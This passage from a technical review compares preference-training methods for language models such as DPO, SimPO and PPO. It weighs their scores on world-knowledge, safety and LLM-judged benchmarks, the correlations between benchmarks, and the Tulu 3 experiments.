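DPO multiplied Arena-Hard scores by 1.5 to 2.9 but lowered world-knowledge scores in all three models. The 95% confidence intervals for world knowledge are ±0.5 points, so these losses are probably real. The intervals for instruction-following are about ±3.5 points, too wide to establish any change. Safety improved by 5 points for the Magpie model, so preference training can bring benefits beyond style.

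A second comparison covers five preference methods, all starting from the UltraChat model:

| | World knowledge | Instruction-following | Safety | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 23.2 | 41.4 | 47.9 | 4.4 |
| ORPO | 23.6 | 42.9 | 43.1 | 11.5 |
| KTO | 22.1 | 42.4 | 47.4 | 10.6 |
| R-DPO | 21.7 | 39.6 | 47.4 | 13.6 |
| DPO | 21.4 | 39.4 | 46.8 | 13.8 |
| IPO | 21.3 | 38.6 | 48.5 | 15.7 |

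The methods' ranking on Arena-Hard is nearly the reverse of their rankings on world knowledge and instruction-following (rank correlation −0.9 for both), though five methods is a very small sample. No method improved on the starting model in every column.

Some of these figures need caution because the two comparisons give different values for the same models. The UltraChat model's Arena-Hard score is 9.2 or 4.4, and the safety score after DPO is 48.5 or 46.8, depending on the comparison. DPO therefore appears to improve safety in one comparison and reduce it in the other.

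SimPO is not among the five methods, so SOS-Bench offers only indirect evidence about it. Feuer and colleagues correctly list the SimPO paper among those whose main text relies entirely on LLM judges, since Meng and colleagues put their mathematics and knowledge results in appendices.

The three scores are also meant to represent broader qualities. Feuer and colleagues count one model as more honest than another if it does better on world knowledge, arguing that a model cannot tell the truth without knowing it. A fall in this score is evidence of lost knowledge or reasoning ability, but only weak evidence of dishonesty, because a model can misstate a fact it knows or admit that it doesn't know one.

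### Do the two kinds of benchmark agree?

Feuer and colleagues also compared how benchmarks score eight leading models. LiveBench and Stanford's HELM test collection use questions with known answers. Arena-Hard uses an LLM judge, and Chatbot Arena uses human votes.

| Pair of benchmarks | Correlation |
|---|---|
| LiveBench and HELM | 0.94 |
| Arena-Hard and Chatbot Arena | 0.81 |
| HELM and Chatbot Arena | 0.68 |
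| LiveBench and Chatbot Arena | 0.65 |
| LiveBench and Arena-Hard | 0.51 |
| HELM and Arena-Hard | 0.40 |

The judge's scores agree fairly well with the human votes and less well with the tests. The votes agree with the tests better than the judge's scores do, which might mean that people give more weight to correctness than the judge does.

Eight models are too few to be sure of either pattern. The approximate 95% confidence interval is 0.25 to 0.96 for a correlation of 0.81, and −0.42 to 0.86 for a correlation of 0.40. Restricting the comparison to leading models may also have lowered the correlations.

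A low correlation also doesn't show which benchmark is at fault. A test with fixed answers cannot show which of two correct explanations is clearer, or whether a letter has the right tone, and many of AlpacaEval's prompts ask for this kind of help. An automatic checker may also mark a correct answer wrong because of its format. If preference training improves open-ended answers, these tests could miss the improvement entirely. But an LLM judge's scores could rise by the same amount whether explanations became better or only more attractive.

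### Votes on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena ranks models by human votes on open-ended answers, without an LLM judge. Meng and colleagues submitted their SimPO-trained version of Gemma-2-9B-it to see whether users agreed with the automatic scores. The original model ranked 36th. By 16 September 2024, the SimPO version ranked 25th, the highest of any model with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

The votes confirm the direction of the change on AlpacaEval 2, but not its size. LC against GPT-4 Turbo rose there from 51.1% to 72.4%, or from 0.04 to 0.96 in log-odds. If each model had a single strength, as in the Bradley-Terry model, these scores would imply that the SimPO version beats the original on about 72% of prompts. But it could also have climbed the rankings if voters preferred it on only 55% of prompts, a log-odds difference of 0.20, which is less than a quarter of what the judge's scores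 imply. A change in rank can't distinguish between these cases, because eleven places may cover a small difference in strength when many models are close together.

The order of the models also differs. The SimPO model scored far above the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo (55.0%) and Claude 3 Opus (40.5%) on AlpacaEval 2, but 24 models ranked above it on Chatbot Arena. Chatbot Arena users write their own questions, which differ from AlpacaEval's, and the SimPO model learned from a reward model whose preferences may be closer to the judge's than to the voters'.

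Voters may also share the judge's stylistic preferences. On AlpacaEval 2, the SimPO model's answers were about 17% longer than the original model's. If its answers on Chatbot Arena were also longer, their length could explain part of its rise in the ranking. Comparing its ranking with and without a correction for length and formatting would help settle this.

Meng and colleagues trained one Gemma model with SimPO and another with DPO, but submitted only the SimPO model to Chatbot Arena. The two scored almost the same on Arena-Hard, so the DPO model might have ranked just as high. The Chatbot Arena result is therefore good evidence that preference training improved Gemma in users' judgment, but not that SimPO did so better than DPO.

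### The comparison in Tulu 3

*Tulu 3* (2024), which describes an openly documented recipe for training a general assistant, compares SimPO, DPO, length-normalised DPO and PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. The team used each method to train an early version of its model on UltraFeedback. Its test suite gives 12 scores for knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, programming, instruction-following and safety, and only one of them comes from AlpacaEval.

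| | Configurations tried | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 55.7 |
| SimPO | 2 | 51.8 and 52.9 |
| DPO | 1 | 55.2 |
| PPO | 2 | 54.5 and 55.5 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 6 | 46.8 to 57.3 |

Both SimPO models scored about 3 to 4 points below the starting model, and only length-normalised DPO improved on it. Five supervised fine-tuning runs of the 8-billion-parameter model with different random seeds had averages within 0.3 points of one another. SimPO's drop is much larger, although preference training may vary more between runs.

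The comparison was unequal, however, because it included six runs of length-normalised DPO and two of SimPO, both at the same learning rate. The number of passes through the data also mattered. With $\beta = 5$ and a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$, length-normalised DPO scored 57.3 after one pass and 53.4 after three. The only run of ordinary DPO used three passes, so it might also have scored higher after one.

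Length-normalised DPO uses a reference model, but with $\beta = 2$ and three passes its average still fell to 46.8, lower than either SimPO score.

The team chose length-normalised DPO for its final models, which had performed best in the comparison and was simpler and faster than PPO. In a later test, PPO scored slightly lower than DPO and took 28 hours on two computing nodes, while DPO took 4 hours on one. The team also computed the reference model's log-probabilities in advance, which removes most of SimPO's memory advantage.

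### More pairs, different labellers and checkable rewards

*Tulu 3* also tests whether more responses per prompt help. The team formed more pairs from UltraFeedback's four responses to each prompt, enlarging the dataset from 64,000 pairs to 180,000 and then 383,000. The largest dataset gave about the same average score as the smallest, and the GSM8K and AlpacaEval scores fell slightly. Adding new prompts clearly improved several scores. These results give no reason to expect large gains from using all four responses, although the experiment used DPO on many pairs rather than InfoNCA or REFA.

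The choice of labeller affected scores on this suite less than it affected win rates. *Tulu 3* used five language models to label the same 10,000 prompts and responses, and the averages after DPO ranged only from 56.6 to 57.3. On AlpacaEval 2, replacing PairRM with ArmoRM raised DPO's LC by 7.9 points. The two experiments don't conflict, because the five labellers in *Tulu 3* were all capable general models, whereas PairRM is small and fairly weak.

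Adding preference pairs written for mathematics and programming did not improve the scores in those subjects and slightly lowered the average score. Adding pairs about following precise instructions did improve the score for that skill.

The team therefore added a stage for mathematics after preference training, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model answers about 30,000 prompts whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems or instructions with a stated constraint. It receives a reward of 10 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. PPO trains the model to increase its expected reward, subject to the usual KL penalty. This stage needs neither a labeller nor a learned reward model, but it works only for tasks where a program can check the answer.
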